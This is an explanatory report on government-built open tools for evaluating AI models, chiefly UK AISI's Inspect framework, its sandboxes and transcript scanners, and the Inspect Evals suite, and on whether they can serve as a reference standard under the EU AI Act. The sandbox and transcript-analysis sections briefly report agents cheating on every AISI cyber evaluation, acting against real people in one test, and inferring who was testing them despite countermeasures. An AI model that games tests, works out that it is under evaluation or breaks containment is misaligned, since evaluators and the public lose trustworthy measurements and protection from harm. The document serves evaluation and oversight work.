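# Government-built open tools for evaluating AI models, and whether they can serve as an independent standard

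## Why a regulator needs a standard that developers did not write

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model a set of problems under stated conditions and scores its attempts by a rule. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon. Developers run evaluations on their own models before release. Universities, specialist companies and, since 2023, a few public institutes run them too. Some of the institutes also build evaluation tools and release them for free, so a public tool could in principle become the standard for judging a developer's private tests.

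DualChem is a recent example of an evaluation, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts picked the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. They also usually still answered when they had recognised a question as possibly dangerous. Neither result is visible in a model's code or specifications, so somebody has to ask the questions and mark the answers.

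### The duty to evaluate

Regulators depend on tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and has to rely on published scores, technical reports, audits and news of incidents.

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a significant impact across the Union, through either the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission says the duty applies to a small number of providers of the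 most advanced models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models already on the market before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act does not specify how to carry out such an evaluation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Act offers little guidance beyond the phrase about protocols and tools, and that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI likewise explains why evaluation matters but not how to do it. There is a decent reason for this vagueness, since a method fixed in a statute in 2024 would be obsolete by now, whereas a reference to the state of the art stays current as the field changes. European lawmakers have long used the phrase "state of the art" this way. *Standardization and the state of the art*,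 by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, describes it as an abstract legal concept that is important in EU product safety law even though the relevant legislation never defines it.

In July 2025 the Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies may take another route, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". In the same glossary, "best practice" means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose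 AI models with systemic risk" as the best at the time for assessing and reducing those risks.

### How developers come to set their own bar

Read together, the two definitions produce a circle:

1. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art and does not define the term.
2. The code defines it as the forefront beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers accept among themselves. Developers therefore fix the baseline from which anyone measures "beyond".
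3. Developers also do much of the work past that baseline, because they hold the unreleased models, the logs and the data that the work requires.
4. Under Measure 10.1 of the code, a developer that relies on a state-of-the-art method writes its own justification for the choice. It keeps this on file in case the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, asks for it.
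5. The Office then has to compare the justification with the practice of the field, which leads back to step 2.

Step 3 is the most open to dispute because it is a claim about who does the work, while the other steps follow from the legal texts. The evidence for it is mostly about who controls evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading companies largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further and claims that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes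 test some models before release, though they do so by invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside their companies, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what those evaluators may publish.

The code also encourages developers to change the standard themselves. Under one of its recitals, a developer who can show equal or better safety by a more efficient method should get credit for advancing the state of the art. This makes sense as a way to promote research, but it leaves open who decides what counts as equal and what tool they use to measure it.

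A hypothetical case shows how this could go wrong without anyone cheating. A developer named Alder wants to know whether its new model could help criminals attack company networks. Its engineers write 40 practice break-ins, give the model a basic set of hacking tools and stop each attempt after 30 steps. The model succeeds in 6. Alder had decided beforehand that fewer than 20 successes would mean low risk, so it releases the model and publishes the method. Two competitors with their own release dates to meet adopt the method because it is cheap to run and lets them compare scores. Providers now accept Alder's test among themselves, which makes it best practice. A year later, Alder adds ten break-ins, raises the limit to 40 steps and tells the AI Office that the new version goes beyond best practice. With better tools and 300 steps, the original model would have succeeded in 25 of the 40 break-ins,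 but nobody ran that test, and the AI Office has no test of its own that would reveal the gap.

This kind of copying is common. Dave and colleagues note that lasting benchmarks, which are standard tests that many people run, come to define what counts as progress and set the agenda for later researchers. This becomes a problem when a regulator relies on the results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators who use a score treat it as informative about the underlying ability, and that a model that passes a worn-out or strategically designed test may differ a good deal from what its score implies. Alder's engineers had no strategy when they made the first attempt that other people copied.

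The circle is less tight than the five steps suggest. The code places the state of the art at the forefront of research and governance, and its wording doesn't limit that to companies. Some of its requirements also don't depend on what developers usually do. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, must at least match what the relevant criminals could manage, and outside evaluators must usually take part. The AI Office could use the elicitation rule to challenge Alder's 30 steps, but it would need an evaluation to find out what a determined criminal could get out of the model.

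Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in the memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, start from the openness of the wording. They argue that if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, then acceptance by providers cannot establish it, and the wider community of experts has to. They also concede that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to settle competing claims. They propose that the AI Office, with help from its panel of scientists, assess whether providers could feasibly adopt a candidate method, whether its burden is in proportion to its effect, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Future Society (2026), the think tank that co-wrote the memo, adds in its summary that the Office should keep a register of methods that currently qualify. This design is reasonable, but it depends on evidence that somebody has to produce. Developers know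 most about what is feasible for them, and outsiders can verify a result by reproducing it only if they have the software, the problems and a model to run them on.

American legislators face the same gap. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. In September California created an official designation for independent verification organisations, though no developer has to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues survey these laws and several pending bills, and note that many of them acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI tools or the verifiers themselves. An auditor without such standards will probably use the developer's own test, because it is already available.

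### The public institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that could produce a better standard for regulators to borrow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that states are building the capacity to evaluate models faster than they are requiring evaluation, and names the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU as examples. The EU is a poor example for the most advanced models, because its requirement has applied since August 2025, while the Commission has committed to fund an evaluation capacity by 2027.

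The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the British science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and note that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its tools. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

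Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its draft guidance on running evaluations dates from its time as CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, which leaves it poorly placed to lead at the moment.

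The two institutes also work through an international network that began in 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

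### Software, tasks and a procedure

These bodies can supply software, tasks or a procedure for judging results. Each would have changed something different in Alder's case, though people often call all three "evaluation tools".

An evaluation framework is software that gives a model the test problems, connects it to the tools the test allows, records what happens and computes the score. AISI's Inspect is a framework that anyone can download and modify. It does not supply the problems, so Alder could run its 40 break-ins on Inspect, keep the limit of 30 steps and still count 6 successes. The benefit would be that an outsider with Alder's files and access to the model could rerun the test with 300 steps.

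A task is a ready-to-run evaluation with a set of problems, a way for the model to attempt them and a scoring rule. A task suite is a maintained collection of tasks, and Inspect Evals is the suite built on Inspect. With a public suite, Alder would not choose the questions, but models may learn public questions in training. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments therefore need their own tests, with questions no model has seen. Scale earns money from such tests, but NIST has come to a similar view. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data. Secrecy may not always help. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, test-makers, customers and regulators, and found that private questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it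 on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so the result is only a reason to check whether private questions help.

A procedure specifies how to run a test and interpret the result, including how many attempts the model gets, how large its computing budget is, how to report uncertainty, and which results should cause concern. CAISI's draft Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations, which NIST (2026) mentions in its account of the network's discussions, is an early attempt at part of such a procedure. A rule requiring testers to keep raising the step limit until the success rate levels off would have exposed much of Alder's mistake without changing any of the questions.

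A tool, task or procedure becomes a reference standard when someone judges other people's evaluations against it. Wide use does not make it one. Every developer in Europe could run its tests on Inspect, and the AI Office could still accept whatever questions and step limits the developers chose.

It is unclear whether public bodies can set the state of the art or only follow it. Developers have each new model first and know best how to get results out of it, and an institute that depends on their goodwill may end up packaging methods they have already improved on. But a public institute has reason to search hard for a result that would delay a model's release, and the developer has little. The institute would not have to outdo Alder's engineers at everything. In the invented case, it needed access to the model, Alder's 40 break-ins, better tools and the patience to let the model run for 300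 steps.

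## Building the software: how Inspect runs an evaluation

An institute would need a framework such as Inspect to rerun Alder's 40 break-ins with a limit of 300 steps. UK AISI released Inspect for free in spring 2024. *Updates on AISI's work* dates the release to 21 April, though other AISI pages put it in May. JJ Allaire created the framework, and AISI now develops it with his organisation, Meridian Labs. Inspect is a Python library that connects to more than 20 providers of AI models and can also test models that run on the evaluator's own computers.

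### A ten-question test

According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, a task consists of a dataset (the problems and their correct answers), a solver (which gets an answer from the model) and a scorer.

Suppose an evaluator types ten short questions about computer security into a spreadsheet, with the questions in a column headed "input" and the answers in a column headed "target". One question asks why a website should add random characters to each password before scrambling and storing it. The target answer is that two users with the same password then get different stored values. Apart from a few lines that load the library, this is the whole test:

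```python
@task
def ten_questions():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("ten_questions.csv"),
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

Inspect reads the first row of the spreadsheet and sends the question to the model. The solver here, `generate()`, only collects the reply. The scorer then uses a language model to check whether the reply matches the target, because a correct answer could be worded in many ways. Inspect does the same for the other nine rows, calculates the share of correct answers and writes a log.

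The evaluator runs the test on Model A, then changes the model's name in the command to run it on Model B. Suppose A gets 8 right and B gets 7. The evaluator should check which model graded the answers before concluding that A knows more. By default, Inspect has each model grade its own answers, but the evaluator can choose one grader for both. If both models then get 7, A's extra point came from lenient marking.

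Other scorers avoid this problem. One checks whether the target text appears in the reply. It is cheap to run and always gives the same reply the same mark, but it fails correct answers that are worded differently from the target and passes replies that list every possible answer.

The two scores alone would not have revealed the grading problem, but the logs would. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains what each log contains:

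- whether the run finished, and the error if it failed
- the task, the model and the time
- the solver and the settings for the model
- the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write)
- the overall score
- the input, output, target and score for every question

By default, the log also keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model. A second person could therefore open A's log, find the generous mark and correct it. Inspect's function for correcting scores keeps the old score alongside the new one and records who made the change and why.

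That history helps prevent confusion, but it offers little protection against fraud because the same library lets anyone load, change and save a log. A regulator that received a log from a developer would still have to decide whether to trust it or rerun the test.

To rerun an evaluation, a second person needs more than the log. They need the task file, the spreadsheet, the same settings, access to both models and the grader, and the version of the evaluator's code that produced the result, which the viewer displays, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*. The version of Inspect matters too, because the software changes quickly. UK AISI's list of changes dates version 0.3.285 to 25 October 2026, and a later fix addressed damaged logs that Inspect had read as empty.

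Inspect can also resume an interrupted run from its log and reuse the answers it already has. This is convenient for the test's author but hazardous for a regulator, because a retry runs code named in the log. AISI therefore tells users to retry only logs they trust.

### When the model has to act

In Alder's break-ins, the model has to explore a network and react to what it finds, so they can't be run as a list of questions. A model that uses tools over many steps is called an agent. Security tests for agents are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer.

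For such a test, the evaluator replaces `generate()` with an agent solver, gives it tools such as a command line and names a sandbox. The run then goes like this:

1. Inspect sends the model its assignment and a list of the tools.
2. The model replies with a request, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. Inspect passes the command to the sandbox and collects the output.
4. Inspect adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
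5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit.
6. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.

The evaluator can set limits on messages, tokens, time and cost. In AISI's tutorial, the agent may submit three answers and has to stop after 30 messages. The example is for teaching and isn't a recommendation, but anyone who copies it into a serious test also copies the low message limit, which is set in a single line.

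Long runs also used to produce enormous logs. Each call to the model includes the conversation so far, so a log that keeps every call in full stores the early messages again and again. If each step adds one page, a run of *N* steps fills 1 + 2 + ... + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2 pages. A run of 30 steps fills 465 pages, while a run of 300 fills 45,150, about 97 times as many. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has been able to store repeated messages only once. AISI reports that typical agent logs shrank to about a tenth of their size and that longer ones shrank further. Evaluators therefore have one less reason to keep runs short, although they still have to pay for the model calls.

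The sandbox is meant to contain the damage if the model issues commands that delete files or attack a machine. Inspect and the model both run outside it, and only the commands are sent in. Each problem gets its own sandbox, so one attempt can't interfere with another.

UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes some easy mistakes in setting up a sandbox. The configuration that Inspect generates cuts the sandbox off from the network. If an evaluator writes a custom configuration, perhaps to give the agent more memory, it replaces the generated one completely, and the agent gets internet access unless the evaluator switches the network off again. The default sandbox also identifies its software by a label that the publisher can attach to a newer version, so a test may run on different software next month unless the evaluator specifies the exact version.

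AISI wrote several sandboxes because existing ones were too limited. Some, for example, let an agent run Python but not use files or the internet. In August 2025 it released three as *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The first uses Docker containers, which are light, separate environments that share the host computer's operating system. The second uses Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, and suits larger and more complex environments. The third uses Proxmox to run full virtual machines, for tests where an escape would be most serious. Evaluators following the accompanying guide decide separately how far to restrict the agent's tools, its ability to break into the host, and its contact with outside systems.

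Other organisations can't always use this software as it stands. AISI designed the Kubernetes sandbox around its own infrastructure, and AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says outside users should expect to adopt some of AISI's conventions or modify the code.

A sandbox also does not guarantee containment. AISI warns that a capable model may gain full control of its container, and in 2026 agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. A sandbox can also fail to hide information from the agent inside it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research activity, despite countermeasures. This matters for measurement as well as security, because a model that knows AISI is testing it may behave differently.

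### Reading what the agent did

A ten-question log takes a few minutes to read, but an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of pages, and the final score shows little of what it contains. AISI staff point out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they do damage or misreport their progress. They add that agent tests depend on a lot of other software, which creates many opportunities for bugs. A model may also pass by cheating. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the American centre used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

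Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs, searches thousands of transcripts at once. Its basic unit is the scanner, a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples. One scanner finds cases where the model refused a task it might have been able to do. Another looks for signs that the model had identified the task as a test. A third finds attempts to use a tool the evaluator had not provided. If Alder's model had kept trying to use a missing hacking tool, this scanner would have shown the engineers that their score was too low.

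AISI recommends seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some by hand, sharpen the question, design the scanner, check it against a known answer and use the results. The sixth step needs particular care because many scanners rely on a language model's judgement. If a scanner misses half the refusals, its count will be too low, and somebody has to label a set of transcripts by hand to detect the error.

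For the longest runs, even a good set of scanners leaves the reader with many separate findings. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a package built on Scout that puts these findings on one timeline. The user first writes a configuration for a family of evaluations, defining the kinds of activity to look for. Some scanners then extract facts from the record, such as the tokens used at each turn, and others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. The report links every label to the passage it is based on.

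They tried it on a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to do machine-learning research and write a paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to handle parts of the work. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, and the sub-agents produced 89% of it. A human operator sent 57 messages to sort out practical problems.

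The timeline suggests that the agent worked hard on writing but produced few ideas. Roughly three quarters of the new tokens went to writing and reviewing the manuscript, while about 22,000, or well under 1%, went to thinking up solutions. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising". The finished paper's references also need checking, because 18 of 46 could not be confirmed in public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper on the same problem.

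The labels are weaker evidence than the token counts because Claude Opus 4.7 labelled a transcript of its own work. It labelled the outputs five times and gave 82% of them the same research label each time. Each output got only one main label, so an idea that came up during debugging might not count. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that consistent labels aren't necessarily correct, and that establishing how good the agent is at research would require independent human labels and more runs.

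A regulator will face the same difficulty when a developer reports that it searched its transcripts and found nothing alarming. That finding depends on which model searched the transcripts, which categories it used and how the developer defined them. Transect stores these choices with the results, and an outsider can inspect them if the developer shares them.

### The platform around the framework

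To use Inspect, an evaluator must already have somewhere to run it. In June 2026, UK AISI published a guide to the rest of its technical set-up, introduced in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The institute had spent two years building this infrastructure, and it says most teams build theirs from scratch and rarely document it. The Playbook divides the work into five layers, and an institute repeating Alder's test would probably need at least four.

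Evaluate is the framework itself. Isolate covers the sandboxes and how to match them to the danger of the test. Connect sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the institute can see who sent what to which model and control spending. Run is the platform where researchers work, with its machines, data and computing power. Scale is for using supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. The institute wouldn't need Scale for Alder's model, which is private, but would need it to study a large open model without going through an outside provider.

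AISI suggests that other organisations could use the five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". The Playbook links to open code only where such code exists, so they would get only a description of some parts. A new institute could still use that description to see what it will have to build or buy before it promises an evaluation.

### Building, adopting or buying

A government that wants evaluation software has three options, and the choice affects who can check its results later.

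Like Britain, Singapore has built its own evaluation software. Its AI Verify Foundation developed Project Moonshot, which combines standard tests with red teaming (adversarial testing). OECD's *Project Moonshot* lists the intended users as developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems, who can test an application before and after they release it. A bank, for example, can use Moonshot to check whether its customer chatbot is fit to release. AISI has a different aim, which is to find out whether the newest models could help someone attack the bank.

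Moonshot was in beta in 2024. The AI Verify Foundation has since released a general version that companies can run within their existing systems, along with a web application for checking their practices against 11 principles of AI governance. The project seems to have a smaller following among programmers than Inspect. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open software, recorded 1,281 stars for Inspect in August 2025 and 308 for Moonshot's original code in February 2026. Stars are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they are a crude measure, and compliance teams may not leave any.

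NIST's Dioptra, another free public tool, measures how well a machine-learning model holds up when someone attacks it, for instance by tampering with its training data. Dioptra and Moonshot differ from Inspect because each public body built its tool to answer its own question. The main advantage of building a tool is being able to fit it to that question.

The main disadvantage of building your own framework is the work it takes. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and said Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes.

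Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change, share or sell the software without AISI's permission, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice with it. The software comes with no warranty. If AISI closed, another government could continue developing the existing code. But the licence also lets a developer change Inspect without telling anyone, and it doesn't require anyone to publish tasks or logs. A regulator therefore learns little from a company's statement that it tested a model "with Inspect" unless the company also says which version it used and what it changed.

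In 2025 the EU's AI Office prepared a tender for outside technical help with enforcing the AI Act, worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. Five lots cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The sixth is for an "agentic evaluation interface", which the European Commission's tender notice describes as including software, support with cloud infrastructure and a methodology for testing general-purpose models. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

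In its tender, the Commission asks suppliers to bring in existing public evaluations and write new ones that stay private to the Commission. It also does some of the work itself. In a July 2026 job notice, its AI Office describes its own staff as designing the tools, methods and evaluation framework for enforcing the Act (EU AI Office, 2026). In the United States, the Department of War and the office that oversees US intelligence also asked industry for evaluation software in May 2026, Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

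Buying the software makes sense for a body that has money and a deadline but few engineers. For a regulator, though, a closed product would solve only part of the problem. Neither a developer that disagreed with the result nor an independent scientist could rerun the test, so everyone would have to trust the regulator's supplier.

For most regulators, adopting an open framework and spending the money on private tasks and skilled staff looks like the better choice. They can still put the work out to tender, because a contractor can use open software. However, if the developer and the regulator both use Inspect, a bug in one of its scorers can distort both results in the same direction, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A regulator that adopts Inspect should therefore sometimes mark a sample of transcripts by hand or with different software.

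### What the evaluator still has to choose

None of this software settles what to test, and a badly chosen task produces a perfectly orderly log.

Inspect also leaves the evaluator to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, including which agent solver, tools and limits to use. The AI Security Institute ran leading models with large computing budgets on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare. It found that raising the computing cap changed how capable the models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. Inspect can enforce the cap an evaluator sets, but it can't determine whether that cap is too low.

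The evaluator also has to choose how to score repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Its score is 20% if the test counts one attempt, and 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if the test counts any success in three. A company choosing an assistant for its security team may care mostly about the 20%, while a regulator thinking about criminals, who can usually try again, should care more about the 49%.

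## Choosing and maintaining the shared tasks

Evaluators who use Inspect can write their own tasks or take ready-made ones from Inspect Evals, the public suite created by AISI, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The suite started in May 2024 with a few examples. That November, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described a collection of dozens of evaluations, including most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. Before then, many organisations had each written their own version of the same benchmark, and tests of agents took a long time to set up. With the suite, an evaluator could run a test with a single command.

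By mid-2025 the suite had more than 70 evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* lists more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks as of May 2026. The suite counts a benchmark as one evaluation even when it contains several tasks. For example, ARC, a set of school science questions, has an easy task and a hard one. More than 120 evaluations is a lot of software for a small team to maintain.

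### From a paper to the suite

Most of these evaluations began as research papers with some code attached. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding page for the project, the researchers didn't design their tests for high-stakes uses such as checking a model before release, and they gain little from careful quality control. The project was asking for money at the time, but the complaint is plausible. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running the suite, during which the maintainers found bugs in the original code and papers that left out the exact model settings.

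The suite's maintainers first had to choose which evaluations to include. They kept a list of candidates, scored each on how hard it would be to implement, and gave some preference to abilities that the suite covered poorly. They favoured tests that other researchers had cited, that came from major labs or academic groups, and that were hard enough to separate the best models from one another. They also preferred tests with published results to compare against, and tests in which a model carries out a task over those in which it only answers questions.

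Volunteers did much of the programming in five-week cohorts. One project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Before writing code, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, its scoring and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. Volunteers then worked in pairs and ran each other's evaluations on part of the data. Automated tests checked the basic functions, including any custom tools and scorers.

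Somebody also had to read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could solve the problems. If a tool in the sandbox is broken, every model fails, and the score looks like evidence that they lack the ability.

As a last check, the volunteer ran a leading model on the new version, and the result had to come within 5% of the one published for the original. Volunteers were supposed to use the whole dataset where they could, but because of the cost they often took a random sample, limited to $100 of spending or to 10–20% of the problems.

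Such a small sample makes the check rather weak. Suppose the original test has 500 questions, the published score is 60%, and a volunteer runs 50 questions on a perfect copy. If "5%" means five percentage points, the copy passes with 28 to 32 correct answers. Chance alone will put it outside that range about 47% of the time. A copy with a bug that lowers the true score to 50% will still pass about 22% of the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. They also say results outside the range were fairly common and the team had to investigate each one, often because the original paper didn't include its settings.

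Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the copy matches the original. For example, a volunteer might add Alder's 40 break-ins to the suite. Alder's published score is 6 out of 40, or 15%, so the new version passes if the model succeeds in 4 to 8. If the volunteer raises the limit of 30 steps to 300 and the model then succeeds in 25, or 62.5%, the new version fails the check, even though it measures what the model can do much better. The volunteer could restore the old limit by default and offer the longer run as an option, but anyone who used the default settings would repeat Alder's mistake.

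A regulator that borrows a task should therefore treat agreement with the paper only as a test of the programming.

### From suite to register

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own public repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register. Evaluations already in the suite stayed there.

One reason the maintainers give for using separate repositories is that 120 evaluations in one package may need different versions of the same software library, so an update that repairs one evaluation can break another. An evaluation has to stay the same over time for its results to be reproducible. With separate repositories, users can install each evaluation on its own.

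The second reason is that thorough quality checks discourage contributors. The maintainers could not guarantee quality without a long review, and they concluded that doing one for every submission would not scale. Under the new system, most quality checks no longer block an entry. The maintainers plan to show users which good practices an evaluation follows and let them decide how much those practices matter to them.

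To register an evaluation, an author submits a short file that describes it and points to one exact version of the code. Inspect Evals then runs automated checks, for example that the repository is public, that the version exists and that the name is not already taken. For a new entry or a significant change, Anthropic's model Claude reviews the code. It looks for several things:

- whether the task exists where the author says it does
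- whether the code appears able to run, with a dataset and a scorer
- whether the title and description match what the code does
- whether the code contains something dangerous, such as a program that steals passwords

A maintainer can overrule Claude, and an author can appeal. One developer's model helps decide which tests enter a public register, which is a little awkward because evaluators will use some of those tests on that developer's models. The questions are narrow, though, and none is about whether the test measures anything useful, so a task with a bad scoring rule could pass them all.

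The register points to an exact version of each task, so if the author later changes the questions, it still directs a regulator to the old ones until somebody submits an update. The register can't protect against an author deleting the repository, so a regulator that relies on a registered task should keep its own copy.

According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the older part of the suite also has a new maintainer, the London nonprofit Generality Labs, which accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. The software still changes quickly. Version 0.22.0 came out on 25 September 2026 and version 0.30.0 on 23 November, so scores need to be reported with a version number, as they do for Inspect itself.

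The change makes sense for researchers, who want many tests and can judge them for themselves. But it makes the collection less suitable as a reference standard, because a regulator can now infer little about a task's quality from its being listed. The maintainers say they may introduce minimum standards for entry. Until they do, a body such as the AI Office would have to make its own short list of registered tasks, with the exact version of each and a reason for trusting it. This list would fit well with The Future Society's proposal for a register of state-of-the-art methods, and would need far fewer than 120 entries.

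### Who wrote the tests

If developers wrote most of the tasks in the public suite, a regulator that used it would still be judging developers by their own tests. A small sample gives a rough idea of who wrote the tasks. Allaire named four agent benchmarks when AISI announced the suite, Abbas and colleagues mention three evaluations as examples, and the current instructions suggest ARC for a first run. One benchmark appears twice, so the sample has seven.

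| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Who wrote it | Type of author |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | New York University, with authors who also worked at Anthropic and Cohere | University |
| SWE-bench | Fix real faults in software projects | Princeton University and the University of Chicago | University |
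| Cybench | Solve capture-the-flag exercises | Stanford University | University |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require tools such as a web browser | Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT | Developer, with other companies |
| GDM CTF | Solve capture-the-flag exercises | Google DeepMind | Developer |
| AgentHarm | Refuse harmful requests that take several steps | Gray Swan AI and UK AISI, with university researchers | Company and public institute |

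Large developers led two of the seven prominent tests, and universities led three. Seven tests are too small a sample to show what share of the whole suite developers wrote, and the categories overlap more than they appear to in the table. The Allen Institute also trains models, for example, and some GPQA authors have ties to two companies. Still, the sample is evidence against the simplest worry, that the public suite is just a relabeled collection of developers' tests.

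Developers have more influence over which tests become prominent. A benchmark written at a university may go unused, but if several leading companies report scores on it, other researchers cite it and have published results to compare with. It then meets several of the selection criteria that Abbas and colleagues used. Allaire presented the inclusion of most commonly reported benchmarks as a strength, and it does help researchers compare models. But a regulator using the suite would be relying on a set of tests partly determined by which scores companies choose to report, even where the companies wrote none of the questions.

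Another problem is that some of the tests needed have not been written. Academics have good reason to write a new benchmark that leads to a paper and that many people can run cheaply. They have less reason to test whether a model would help a criminal group of a particular size get into a particular kind of network, and to repeat the work for every new model. AgentHarm shows that a public institute can write tasks for the suite as well as maintain it. A regulator probably has to pay for tests that universities have little reason to write and that developers don't want to publish.

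### Open and private tasks

Anyone can check an open task. A developer that disputes its score can read the questions and show others any mistakes in the answer key. This matters in a dispute over whether a company has complied with the law, because the company can see the test it is said to have failed.

Models can learn public questions and answers in training, a problem researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and can solve a share *p* of the remaining questions on its own, its expected score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. A model that can solve 40% of the questions on its own but has memorised 30% of the answers has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%.

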